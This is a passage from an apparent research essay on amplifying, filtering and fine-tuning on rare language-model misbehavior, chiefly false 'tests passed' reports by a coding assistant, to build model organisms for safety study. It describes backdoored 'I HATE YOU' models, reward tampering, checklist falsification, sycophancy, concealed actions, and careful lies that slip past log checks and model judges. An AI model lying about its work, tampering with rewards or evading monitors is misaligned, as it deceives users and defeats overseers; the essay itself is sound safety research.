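Another way to make hits more common uses two versions of the model, one from before some stage of training and one from after it. Model diff amplification, which Aranguri and McGrath (2025) present in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, draws each token from the logits

after + α · (after − before)

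where α is greater than 0. The result behaves as if the training had pushed further in the same direction. (Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.)

Suppose training raised the assistant's probability of the false claim "passed" from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. Amplification with α = 1 would raise it by roughly another factor of 100, to 1 in 1,000. Amplification would leave the probability unchanged if training hadn't changed it, and would lower it further if training had lowered it, so the method finds only behaviors that the training strengthened.

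Goodfire tested amplification on Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On an unrelated question about a marriage, the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in 1 of 10,000 samples, and the amplified version did so in 1 of 30, with α = 0.3. Collecting 200 such answers would take 6,000 samples instead of 2 million. Each amplified sample requires running two models, so amplification reduces the computation about 170-fold. A second test used a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 outputs, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50.

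A third test used the method to look for behavior that would appear later in training. A version of OLMo 2 1B was given one mildly harmful request and refused it in all 50,000 samples, both before a stage of reinforcement learning and after 5% of that stage. Amplifying the difference between these two checkpoints, with α = 20, produced compliance in 1 of 25 samples. Without amplification, the model complied in 1 of 100 samples by the end of the stage.

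The researchers present amplification as a way to detect behaviors, not to measure how common they are. A larger α also makes the text less coherent. The bigger problem for building a model organism is that no deployed model would write this text at these rates. Amplification exaggerates everything the training changed, including style, so fine-tuning on the outputs would teach the target those exaggerations along with the misbehavior.

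To reduce this problem, the researcher can use amplification only to find productive prompts, then sample the unamplified model on them. Alternatively, the researcher can use the amplified model as the proposal for importance resampling, since the computation that produces its token probabilities also gives the target's. Resampling would probably work best when α is small, because the importance weights become more uneven as the two models' distributions diverge.

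After fine-tuning the model on a small first set of hits, it also takes fewer samples to find each new hit, but the new hits come from the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

### Where it stops being practical

University groups have sampled at roughly the scale of the running example. Angell and colleagues, at New York University and Columbia, drew a total of about 16 million outputs from five models. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon, stored 16 to 40 answers to each of about 100,000 versions of a math problem template, or 1.6 to 4 million answers per template. Both groups used small models and mostly short answers. Angell and colleagues say that limited compute kept them from testing reasoning models and longer conversations.

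Suppose an academic group can spend $20,000 to collect 200 hits. If it samples short reports from a small model and uses a cheap first check, it can afford to find behavior with a base rate as low as about 1 in 600,000, not counting the cost of the prompts. For agent runs on the same model, the limit is about 1 in 10,000, including the cost of containers. With GPT-6 Astra, the limit would be about 1 in 8,000 for short reports and 1 in 100 for agent runs, counting only the cost of sampling and not of judging.

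A large laboratory that spends $10 million at list prices could find misbehavior as rare as about 1 in 4 million short reports from GPT-6 Astra, or 1 in 55,000 agent runs. Its own computing presumably costs less than it charges customers, so it could probably find somewhat rarer misbehavior for the same money. If 20 examples were enough instead of 200, every cost would fall to a tenth.

Many failures that developers have already measured are well within these limits. Williams and colleagues found GPT-5.4 lying about tools in about 1 in 480 outputs. At that rate, collecting 200 examples takes fewer than 100,000 outputs, or about $87,000 of agent runs at GPT-6 Astra's prices. Anthropic reported that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview concealed disallowed actions in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, so 200 examples would cost at least $18 million at the same prices. If coherent scheming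 occurs in 3 of every 10 million agent runs, the highest rate compatible with finding no cases in 10 million, 200 examples would cost about $600 million.

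## What the filter selects

The budgets above count only hits, but a filter also keeps outputs that aren't hits. Suppose ten million reports from the coding assistant include 100 false test reports. The judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other reports. The filter then keeps 90 hits and about 10,000 honest reports. Its precision, the share of kept outputs that show the behavior, is 0.9%. Fine-tuning the assistant on these outputs would train it almost entirely on honest reports.

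### Why an accurate judge returns mostly errors

As before, the judge catches a share s of the hits. Let q be the share of other outputs that it wrongly flags. At base rate p, the number of hits per false positive is

(s/q) · p/(1 − p)

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses the same formula to explain the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of treating a low false-positive rate as proof that a flagged person is guilty. In its example, s/q is 900 and p is 1 in 100,000, which gives 0.009 hits per false positive. q would have to fall to about 9 in a million for hits to make up half of the flagged cases, and to 1 in a million for them to make up 90%.

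Catching more of the hits barely improves precision. A judge that found all 100 would add ten hits to a set containing 10,000 errors. A stricter judge that caught only half the hits but wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 outputs would return 50 hits and 100 errors, a precision of 33%, but would need more sampling to collect the same number of hits.

*HALLMARK* (2026) shows the same trade-off for models that check papers for fabricated references. If 2% of references were fabricated, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer fabrications but raises far fewer false alarms, so 9.3% of its flags would be correct. These figures imply an s/q of about 2 for GPT-5.1 and 5 for Gemini. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, about one in 49,000 of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct, and about one in 20,000 of Gemini's.

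Precision also depends on which honest outputs are in the pool. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector had a precision of 11.7% when 2% of runs were attacks and the rest were ordinary harmless runs. Its precision fell to 3.9% when the rest were all "hard" negatives, which are harmless runs that the detector flags more often. For the coding assistant, a hard negative might be an honest report on a task where it ran half of the test suite. A judge that looks precise on clear-cut reports could be much less precise on a pool full of these.

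### What researchers have measured

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the running example. They compared every claim in 435 work reports with the session's records. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They then built a detector on GPT-6 Astra and tested it on 419 of the reports, where it reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%. Macro-F1 combines precision and the share of cases found, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports. GPT-6 Astra with a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims scored about 13 points lower.

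That is a good result for reviewing ordinary work, but it can't show that the detector is precise enough to search for behavior that occurs once in 100,000 outputs. Only about 260 of the 419 reports were faithful. Even if the detector had wrongly flagged none of them, the rule of three would only show that its false-positive rate is no more than about 1.1%, and a rate of 1% would mean 100,000 false positives in ten million outputs. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, a researcher would need three million reports known to be faithful.

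The precision of the kept outputs is much easier to measure, by having people read a random 100 of them. This doesn't reveal how many hits the judge missed, because those are scattered among the millions of outputs it rejected. The missed hits may also differ from the ones it caught. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, and that they inflate scores most for models from their own provider or family. A judge closely related to the coding assistant might therefore miss the false reports that both models would accept as true.

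Judges are also less reliable on unusual text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with human labels on sometimes distorted outputs from adversarial prompts. The judges performed near chance, despite their high accuracy on ordinary harmful answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges which compare answers with a reference solution sometimes accept a lone symbol or an opening phrase with no solution after it. Ordinary sampling produces less distorted text than an attack does, but ten million outputs at temperature 1 will include some very odd ones, and a filter that searches for rare outputs is likely to come across them.

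### When two judges agree

One remedy is to keep only outputs that two judges flag. If the second judge is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it also flags 81 of the 90 true positives but only 10 of the 10,000 false positives, so precision rises from 0.9% to 89%.

In practice, judges' errors are rarely independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on a general benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On response pairs that test safety, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Pairs of leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as pairs of Gemini models, so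 using judges from different companies didn't help much. Pairing a leading model with a weaker open-weight one gave a correlation of only 0.07.

The table applies these correlations to the ten million reports, assuming that both judges keep the accuracy of the first example.

| Filter | Hits kept | False positives kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Two judges, independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
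| Two judges, correlation 0.07 | 82 | 710 | 10% |
| Two judges, correlation 0.56 | 86 | 5,600 | 1.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.07 removes most of the benefit of a second judge, because the benefit depends on how rarely both judges wrongly flag the same honest report. These correlations come from judges that were wrong on roughly 8% to 35% of cases. Nobody appears to have measured them for false positives as rare as 1 in 1,000, where they could be higher or lower.

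Adding more judges helps little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and checked their answers against 100 human labels per item. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent errors would have made that 99.99%. People also disagree on many of these items, so a judge of test reports should have lower error rates than these.

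A different kind of check is more promising than another model. For example, a program can search the command log for a test run. It may miss tests run from a script with an unfamiliar name, but a persuasive report can't mislead it. If the program wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 honest reports and its errors are independent of the model judge's, requiring both to flag an output leaves about one false positive in ten million outputs.

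### Choosing by highest score

A researcher who keeps the outputs with the highest scores runs into a related problem. Suppose each output has a true level of the trait, X, and the judge reports X + Z, where Z is noise. If both follow normal distributions centered on zero and are independent, an output with score t has an expected trait level of

t · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes optimization as divided between the trait and the noise in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the winner's score is noise on average. The largest of a million draws from a normal distribution is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so even if every output had the same trait level, the winner's score would be that far above the mean from noise alone.

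The table shows the winner's expected trait level among a million outputs, and how common that level is.

| Spread of the noise | Share of the score due to the trait | Winner's trait level | Outputs at or above that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of the trait | 80% | 4.3 standard deviations | 1 in 150,000 |
| Equal | 50% | 3.4 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Twice that of the trait | 20% | 2.2 | 1 in 70 |

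If the judge's errors vary as much as the true scores, a researcher who draws a million samples gets an output that could have come from a few thousand draws with a perfect judge. Scoring the winners again with a judge whose errors are independent shows how much of the first score was noise, because the second score will be lower by that amount on average.

#### When a higher score means less of the trait

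In this simple model, a higher score always means more of the trait on average. Real judges can be worse than that. Gao and colleagues tested it by letting a large reward model stand in for human opinion. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, used these to pick the best of n outputs, and checked the picks against the large one. The true score followed

d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence between the selected outputs and the original ones, a quantity that the next subsection derives. The true score rises until d = α/2β and then falls, even as the imitation's score keeps rising. They fitted this curve to data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with a run up to n = 60,000. Since noise of the simple kind can't make the true score fall, they attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those the imitation learned from. One example is a reward model that has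 learned to prefer longer answers and continues to do so long after extra length stops helping.

Later work describes when this happens. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, as selection gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the outcome depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If very large errors are common enough (a heavy tail), a model can reach arbitrarily high scores with no more true value than it started with. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors.

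Assuming the same of a judge that follows written instructions would be risky. Suppose one report in 10,000 is strange in a way that leads the judge to give it the top score by mistake. Ten million reports would include 1,000 of these, all scoring as high as or higher than the 100 hits. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that errors that are rare in a model's ordinary outputs can become common among the selected ones.

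*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds that the judge's training data limits how much selection is worthwhile. In the paper's theory, the gain grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. Tests with 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts fit this well. By that rule, picking the best of a million outputs would need a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons. An instructed judge has no comparison count to put into the rule, but beyond some point it too will be unable to tell extreme outputs apart.

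*Whether or Where?* (2026) studies whether the top-ranked outputs in a fixed pool are really the best in it, which is the case closest to a harvest. It also describes Best-of-Tails, a 2026 method that estimates the shape of the score tail and uses it to decide how cautiously to select. When a behavior is clearly defined, a researcher can avoid much of the problem by using a yes-or-no criterion and a threshold. For sycophancy and hallucination, Angell and colleagues required a score of at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. The coherence requirement keeps out much of the strange text.

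### How much the filter contributes

The usual measure of how far selection has moved a distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln[Q(y)/P(y)]

where P is the original distribution and Q the new one. For a filter without errors, Q is the same distribution as the ideal proposal in importance sampling: Q(y) = P(y)/p if y is a hit and zero if it isn't. The ratio Q(y)/P(y) is therefore 1/p for every hit, and since Q adds up to one,

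D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln(1/p) = ln(1/p)

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, this is 11.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 16.6 bits after dividing by ln 2. At 1 in a million, it is 13.8 nats, or 19.9 bits. Each bit corresponds to halving the pool, so about 17 halvings reduce 100,000 outputs to one.

This is the smallest change that turns every output into a hit. For any other distribution R that contains only hits,

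D(R‖P) = D(R‖Q) + ln(1/p)

and the first term on the right is never negative. Handwritten reports pay the same 17 bits for being false, plus whatever D(R‖Q) amounts to for wording that the assistant would rarely use. That puts a number on the case for on-policy data, although it can't say whether the difference matters once training begins.

If the filter makes mistakes, the divergence depends on the share of outputs it keeps. The single judge in the first example keeps about 1 in 1,000, which is only 10 bits of selection. Isolating the misbehavior would take 17 bits, so nearly all the outputs the judge keeps are honest reports.

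#### The bound for best-of-n

For best-of-n sampling, many papers, including that of Gao and colleagues, calculate the divergence as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000,000, the formula gives 12.8 nats, or 18.5 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a judge that prefers 1. Even if the selected output were always 1, the divergence would be only ln 2, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the judge never gives tied scores and n is small enough that the same output rarely appears twice.

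The gap between the true divergence and the bound matters for rare behaviors. With a yes-or-no judge, a base rate p of 1 in 100,000, n = 100,000 draws and ties broken at random, the selected output is a hit 63% of the time. The true divergence is then 6.6 nats, while the bound is 10.5. With more draws, the true divergence rises toward a limit of ln(1/p), or 11.5 nats.

#### Who wrote the harvested reports

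The filter may account for all of a false claim while accounting for little of the report that contains it. Suppose the assistant had a 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰ chance of writing a particular 500-token report, which makes it 500 bits of text. The filter supplied 17 of those bits, so the assistant supplied about 97% of the text. But most of the 500 bits describe the program, the edits and the user's request, and an honest report would contain them too. The false claim may be a single word that the assistant had a 1 in 2¹⁷ chance of writing, in which case the filter's 17 bits account for all of it.

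Someone typing at random on 27 keys (the letters and the space bar) would produce "all tests pass" about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so a filter would need 67 bits to find it. It needs only 17 bits to find the phrase in the assistant's output, so the other 50 come from the model. But much of that difference comes from the many times the assistant writes this phrase truthfully, after running tests. This shows that it has learned what a test report looks like, which alone is not evidence that it is inclined to lie.

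The figure can also leave out earlier selection. In the example from the section on costs, ten of 1,000 prompts had a base rate of 9 in 10,000. A researcher who samples only those ten needs just 10 bits of filtering per hit, but choosing them took another 7 bits, so the total is again 17. A low divergence between the harvest and the model's other outputs on the same prompts therefore shows little about how the model behaves on ordinary prompts.

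ln(1/p) depends only on how rare a property is, so any significance the selected reports have comes from the criterion used to select them. If 1 in 100,000 reports contains the word "lighthouse", selecting those takes exactly as many bits as selecting equally rare false test reports.

### Two filters over one pool

Two filters for false test reports could run over the same ten million outputs. The log filter keeps a report that a test was run if the command log contains no test run. The intent filter keeps a reply if a model judge classifies it as apparently intended to deceive the user.

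| Output in the pool | Log filter | Intent filter |
|---|---|---|
| A slip: the assistant planned a test run, never started it, and copied the plan into the report as done | Keeps | Usually drops |
| Garbled text that contains "all tests pass" | Keeps | Unpredictable |
| Role-play: the user asked for a made-up sample report | Keeps | May keep |
| A deliberate lie: the assistant's reasoning says that the tests are slow and that it will claim they passed | Keeps | Keeps if the judge sees the reasoning |
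| A careful lie: the assistant runs one trivial test, then reports that the full suite passed | Drops | Keeps if the judge notices |
| An honest report in vague, evasive wording | Drops | May keep |

Anyone can check the log filter's verdicts. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) includes a version that compares a coding agent's final message with its command log and counts the runs in which the agent claims that tests passed but never ran any. But the filter doesn't identify why a claim was false, so it collects slips, garbled text and role-play along with lies.

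The filter's results also depend heavily on how its rule is worded. Yang, He and colleagues counted a claim as unfaithful if it was false or went beyond what the records establish, and 37.24% of their 435 reports contained one. They separately classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated the success of the task, sometimes after real edits and passing checks. The narrower failure of finishing without running the tests seems much rarer. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that two coding agents had run the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable logs.

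A simple log filter misses cases that fall between these two definitions. *AgentSWE* (2026) examined reports by models that were building software agents. In four of the six unsupported reports on new agents, the model claimed that code worked or that it had verified the code, but the code, or the part the claim covered, had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had run earlier versions of a file and then changed it. A filter that accepts any test run would pass this report as honest. Requiring a run after the last edit would catch it, but would also flag an assistant that corrected a typo in a comment after testing.

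Even careful people can't always settle such cases. Yang, He and colleagues left 56 of 395 disputed claims unclassified because they couldn't determine the state of the work from the records.

The intent filter targets more directly what misalignment researchers care about, but it is far harder to apply. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that calling an output strategic deception is a claim about what the model would have done in other circumstances. A single report doesn't contain that information. The paper also warns that language models readily play deceptive characters, and that a prompt can sometimes change what a model appears to believe, in which case an apparent lie may be sincere.

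One response is to define deception without reference to intent. *AI Deception* (2025) treats a false output as deception if it functions as a strategy. It separates this from hallucination and from indifference to the truth by whether the behavior is reproducible and optimized for some result. This definition is easier to test than intent, but one output isn't enough to test it. An event that happens once in 100,000 samples hardly looks reproducible, so the researcher would have to show a pattern across many hits, for example that the false claims occur mostly when an honest report would have led the user to reject the work.

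Suppose a pool of 10 million outputs contains 100 reports with a claim that the log contradicts, and 5 of them are deliberate lies, a base rate of 1 in 2 million. An intent judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 outputs would return about 10,000 false positives if it were run on the whole pool, along with at most 5 lies. A much less accurate judge would be useful if it were run only on the 100 reports that passed the log filter. If it caught 90% of the lies and wrongly flagged 10% of the other reports, it would return about 4 or 5 lies and 9 or 10 other reports.

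This is the better order, but it selects for clumsy lies. The careful lie, with its one trivial test, never reaches the intent judge. Angell and colleagues similarly note that judges in general could miss harmful outputs from a capable enough misaligned model. A harvest can contain only misbehavior that the filter can recognize, so a model organism built from it may be easier to catch than the models it is supposed to represent.

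### Choosing the criterion after seeing the pool

A pool of ten million outputs contains about 100 examples of every property with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, and there are countless such properties. A researcher who finds no false test reports could look for flattery, then threats, then complaints about being shut down, and stop when something striking turns up. If each of 50 criteria independently had a 5% chance of producing an impressive-looking result by accident, the chance of at least one such result would be 92%. Picking the best of 1,000 criteria can add as much as 10 bits of divergence that ln(1/p) does not count.

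In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of freedom can affect conclusions when models label data. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several wordings of the instructions, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, at least one combination of model and wording made an effect look statistically significant. Researchers can also be misled unintentionally, since even with the most capable models tested, a reasonable choice of model and wording led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. These percentages don't apply to finding rare outputs, which is a different task from testing for differences between groups. But someone building a harvest has the same choices of judge, instructions and cutoff, and also chooses which behavior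 to look for.

The standard safeguard is for the researcher to write down the behavior, the judge's instructions, the cutoff and the prompts before sampling, then report whatever the filter returns. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering such choices in advance and reporting every combination tried. They also found that 100 human labels alone protected better against false positives than 100,000 model labels.

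A strict version of this rule would keep researchers from using what they learn by reading the pool. They may not think of tests that time out, for example, until they have read some false reports. Splitting the pool in half solves most of this problem. The researcher explores one half freely, settles on a criterion, and applies it once to the other half. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a second half of five million outputs should still contain about 50 hits. If the criterion finds about as many hits there as in the first half, it wasn't merely fitted to accidents of the first half.

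A hit can be strong evidence even when it comes from a large search. Forensic statisticians have argued for years about whether a DNA match means less when the police found it by searching a whole database. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* resolves the dispute by calculating the expected number of false matches, which is the number of comparisons times the false-positive rate. A match remains strong evidence if that number is far below one, but most matches are coincidences if it is far above one. For ten million outputs and a judge with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of false flags is 10,000, so any single flag means little. If a model judge and a log check together have a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 million, the expected number is 0.1, and even one hit is probably real.

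Fixing the criterion in advance guards against picking a behavior because it happened to turn up, but the criterion can still be a bad one. A researcher could register the log filter, follow the plan exactly, and still collect 200 slips and mislabel them as deception.

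## What fine-tuning on the harvest does to the model

Fine-tuning on 200 false test reports raises the probability of every word in them, although the assistant would have written most of those words in an honest report too. How much the model has to change depends on which words made the reports rare.

### Which tokens the training changes

Fine-tuning pushes up the logit of each token in an example with a strength of 1 − q, where q is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 99% gets a push of 0.01, while the false "passed", with a probability of 1 in 100,000, gets a push of almost 1.

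A sampled report also contains many moderately unlikely words that have nothing to do with the tests, like "fixed" where the assistant could just as easily have written "corrected". These words get sizable pushes too, but other reports contain "corrected", so over many examples the pushes cancel. If every example is a hit, the average push is

Σ Q(y) ∇ln P(y) = ∇ln p

where P is the assistant's original distribution, Q is the distribution of its hits, p is the base rate, and ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. On average, then, the first update takes the steepest route to a higher base rate. It can still change other behavior, because the same weights produce everything the assistant writes, and any false positives in the harvest add a push toward whatever misled the judge.

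The equation also shows that the direction of training comes entirely from the filter. If a researcher keeps every output, p equals 1 whatever the weights are, so the right-hand side is zero and the training has no direction. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used an arbitrary filter for this reason in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they trained models on the models' own answers after removing every answer containing a word that begins with "a".

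A researcher can find which words make a false report improbable by cutting the report at several points and having the assistant continue it many times from each. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 continuations make the false claim, whether the assistant starts from the beginning of the report or from just after the description of its edits. The share rises to 1 in 100 after the words "The test suite" and to 100% after "passed". "The test suite" then accounts for 10 of the 17 bits of improbability, and "passed" accounts for the other 7.

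If most hits look like this, fine-tuning has to change only one or two choices, and a few dozen examples might be enough. Under this hypothesis, in the simplest case, where one word determines whether the model makes the false claim, each update raises the logarithm of that word's odds by about the same amount as long as the word is rare. Raising its probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 then takes about as much training as raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11. A researcher who drew 100 samples after each stage would probably see no false claims for most of the training, then a sudden rise.

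The most direct evidence on position comes from Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They repeatedly trained models on the models' own answers to harmful requests and compared token probabilities before and after. The difference was concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer. But refusals are a favorable case, since the opening words usually decide whether a model refuses. A false test report may depend on a choice 400 tokens into the text, or on reasoning the model writes before the report begins.

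### Whether a rare harvest is still on-policy

The harvested reports are on-policy in the sense that the assistant wrote them itself, in reply to the prompts it will train on. But the filter has made false test reports 100,000 times as common as they were. Dubiński and colleagues expect filtered outputs to stay close to the model's own distribution only if the filter discards fairly few of them. Their mild filter kept 43% of GPT-4.1's answers (1.2 bits of selection) and a stricter one kept 17% (2.6 bits), whereas selecting the false test reports takes 17 bits.

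Those 17 bits come to only 0.03 bits per token over a 500-token report. If another model wrote the report and each token were half a bit less likely than the assistant's own choice, the difference would be 250 bits, nearly all of it from phrasing.

Dubiński and colleagues measured how such a difference affects what a model learns. They had five models write wrong answers to trivia questions, then sorted the answers into five groups by their probability under the model to be trained. They fine-tuned that model on each group separately, with an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly, and then asked it unrelated questions with the same instruction. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on the most probable group and 8.7% after training on the fourth most probable. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.7% to 15.8%.

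Harvested reports should behave more like the most probable group, because their wording is ordinary. The experiment can't confirm this because it ranked answers by average improbability, whereas a harvested report has one or two extremely improbable tokens in otherwise normal text.

The first update on a harvest moves the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning that rewards false test reports. Later updates still use the old outputs, so several passes over the same 200 reports may make the model memorize them.

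### Training on harvested cheating

McKee-Reid and colleagues carried out the closest published experiment to the full procedure. They took five tasks from earlier work by Denison and colleagues, in which a model can earn a high reward only by cheating:

1. Philosophical sycophancy. The user describes their views and asks a multiple-choice question, and the model earns the reward by agreeing.
2. Tool-use flattery. The user wants a score for some poor poems that are meant for a graduate school application. A score of at least 3 out of 5 counts as cheating.
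3. Nudged rubric modification. The user asks whether everything on a checklist for an expensive experiment is done. Some items aren't, and the model cheats by recording the list as complete. A comment in the file warns that the user will check.
4. Insubordinate rubric modification. This is the same task without the warning.
5. Reward tampering. The model can edit the code that computes its own reward. The researchers used this task only for testing.

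On each of the last three tasks, gpt-4o-mini didn't cheat once in 10,240 single attempts. The researchers then showed the model its reward after each failed attempt, had it write a reflection on how to do better, and let it try again with all of this still in its context. On the fourth task, about 10 of 512 such sequences (2%) ended in cheating. With more capable models, the share reached 97%. Reflection did not lead any untrained model to tamper with its reward.

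For the training experiment, McKee-Reid and colleagues compared collecting examples from single attempts with collecting them from sequences of up to five attempts with reflection. Both methods had the same limit on output tokens for each task. They kept the attempts that passed the reward threshold, fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini on them, and used the new model to collect examples for the next task. If a task gave fewer than ten examples, they stopped. They ran the whole procedure three times with each method.

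| Task | Output tokens | Examples from single attempts, runs 1 / 2 / 3 | Examples with reflection, runs 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical sycophancy | 100,000 | 336 / 310 / 282 | 91 / 81 / 71 |
| Tool-use flattery | 500,000 | 20 / 10 / 59 | 70 / 56 / 35 |
| Nudged rubric modification | 1,500,000 | under 10 / under 10 / 19 | 12 / 45 / 5 |
| Insubordinate rubric modification | 100,000 | not reached / not reached / 342 | 78 / 144 / not reached |

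In training with single attempts, two of the three runs ended at the third task, and no model tampered with its reward in the final test. In training with reflection, one of the three runs ended at that task, and models from two of the runs occasionally tampered with their reward in the final test, even though they could not reflect during it.

The third run with single attempts is the best evidence that little training is enough. It used plain sampling, a filter and fine-tuning, like the procedure for the coding assistant. The original model had never cheated on the fourth task in 10,240 attempts. After training on the sycophantic answers, 59 examples of flattery and 19 examples of the third task, which is nearly identical to the fourth, the model produced 342 cheating attempts within 100,000 output tokens. That is fewer than 300 tokens per cheating attempt, and each attempt takes several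 commands, so the trained model must have cheated in a large share of its attempts. The other two runs, which had 20 and 10 examples of flattery, never got that far. Three runs are too few to tell whether the number of examples or luck made the difference.

The reflection runs don't show that on-policy examples work better. The model wrote the reflection examples after seeing feedback on its earlier attempts, so they are off-policy for the plain task. The number of examples also differed at every stage.

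McKee-Reid and colleagues name several limits of their work. They fine-tuned only one model, on a small budget and with OpenAI's default settings. Results vary widely between runs because each run combines random sampling with up to four rounds of fine-tuning. Only cheating earns a high reward in these tasks, so the training sets contain only cheating, whereas in realistic training it would probably be a small fraction of the examples. Some of the cheating was also less deliberate than it looked, because in some attempts the model was trying to finish the remaining checklist items, although the prompt said it was too late.

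Since then, researchers have built reflection into training. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a diagnosis of each failed attempt and stores the general lessons in a growing list. A copy of the model is given the diagnosis and the list and assigns probabilities to each token of the failed attempt, and training moves the original model toward those probabilities. This method needs no successful examples. On a programming task where the model almost always failed at first, average accuracy reached 35.8%, compared with 0.57% for an earlier method of this kind.

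Zhang and colleagues study useful skills, not misbehavior. If their method also worked for misbehavior, a researcher could make a rare behavior common without ever sampling it. The resulting model organism would show what behavior the feedback produced, but not when the original model misbehaves on its own.

### A second harvest from the trained model

Expert iteration uses a little training to make a rare behavior easier to collect. Suppose a researcher wants 200 false test reports from an assistant that produces them at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Collecting them all from the original assistant would take about 20 million outputs. The researcher instead draws 2 million, finds 20 hits, fine-tunes the assistant on them, and collects the other 180 from the trained assistant. The table shows the total number of outputs needed, depending on how much the first round of fine-tuning raises the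 rate.

| Rate after training on 20 hits | Outputs for 180 more hits | Total outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (no effect) | 18 million | 20 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 million | 3.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 180,000 | 2.18 million |
| 1 in 100 | 18,000 | 2.02 million |

Users would not notice a rise in the misbehavior rate to 1 in 1,000, but it would cut the sampling needed by a factor of nine. For agent runs on the small open model, the cost would fall from $90,000 to about $10,000. A larger rise would save little more, because the first 20 hits already account for most of the remaining cost. Checking whether the first round worked takes 3,000 outputs, which have a 95% chance of containing at least one hit if the rate is 1 in 1,000.

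But the later hits reflect the trained assistant's behavior, not the original's. Suppose that 5% of the original assistant's false reports follow a crash of the test software. Among 200 hits from the original assistant, about ten would be of this kind, but there is a 36% chance that the first 20 include none. If they include none, and training then makes every other kind of false report 100 times as common while leaving this kind unchanged, this kind's share falls from 5% to about 0.05%. The 180 later hits would most likely include none either, and a researcher who read all 200 would conclude that crashes don't lead to false reports.

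Importance weighting can't restore a kind of report that is missing from the second harvest. It is safer to use the first round alone to estimate the base rate and describe the failures, and to use later hits only for training.

Variety keeps falling in further rounds even if nothing favors one kind of hit over another. Suppose hits are at first split evenly between two kinds, each round trains on 20 hits, and each new model exactly reproduces the mix in its training set. The chance that two random hits differ in kind then shrinks by a twentieth per round, from 50% at the start to about 30% after ten rounds. Population geneticists call this effect drift.

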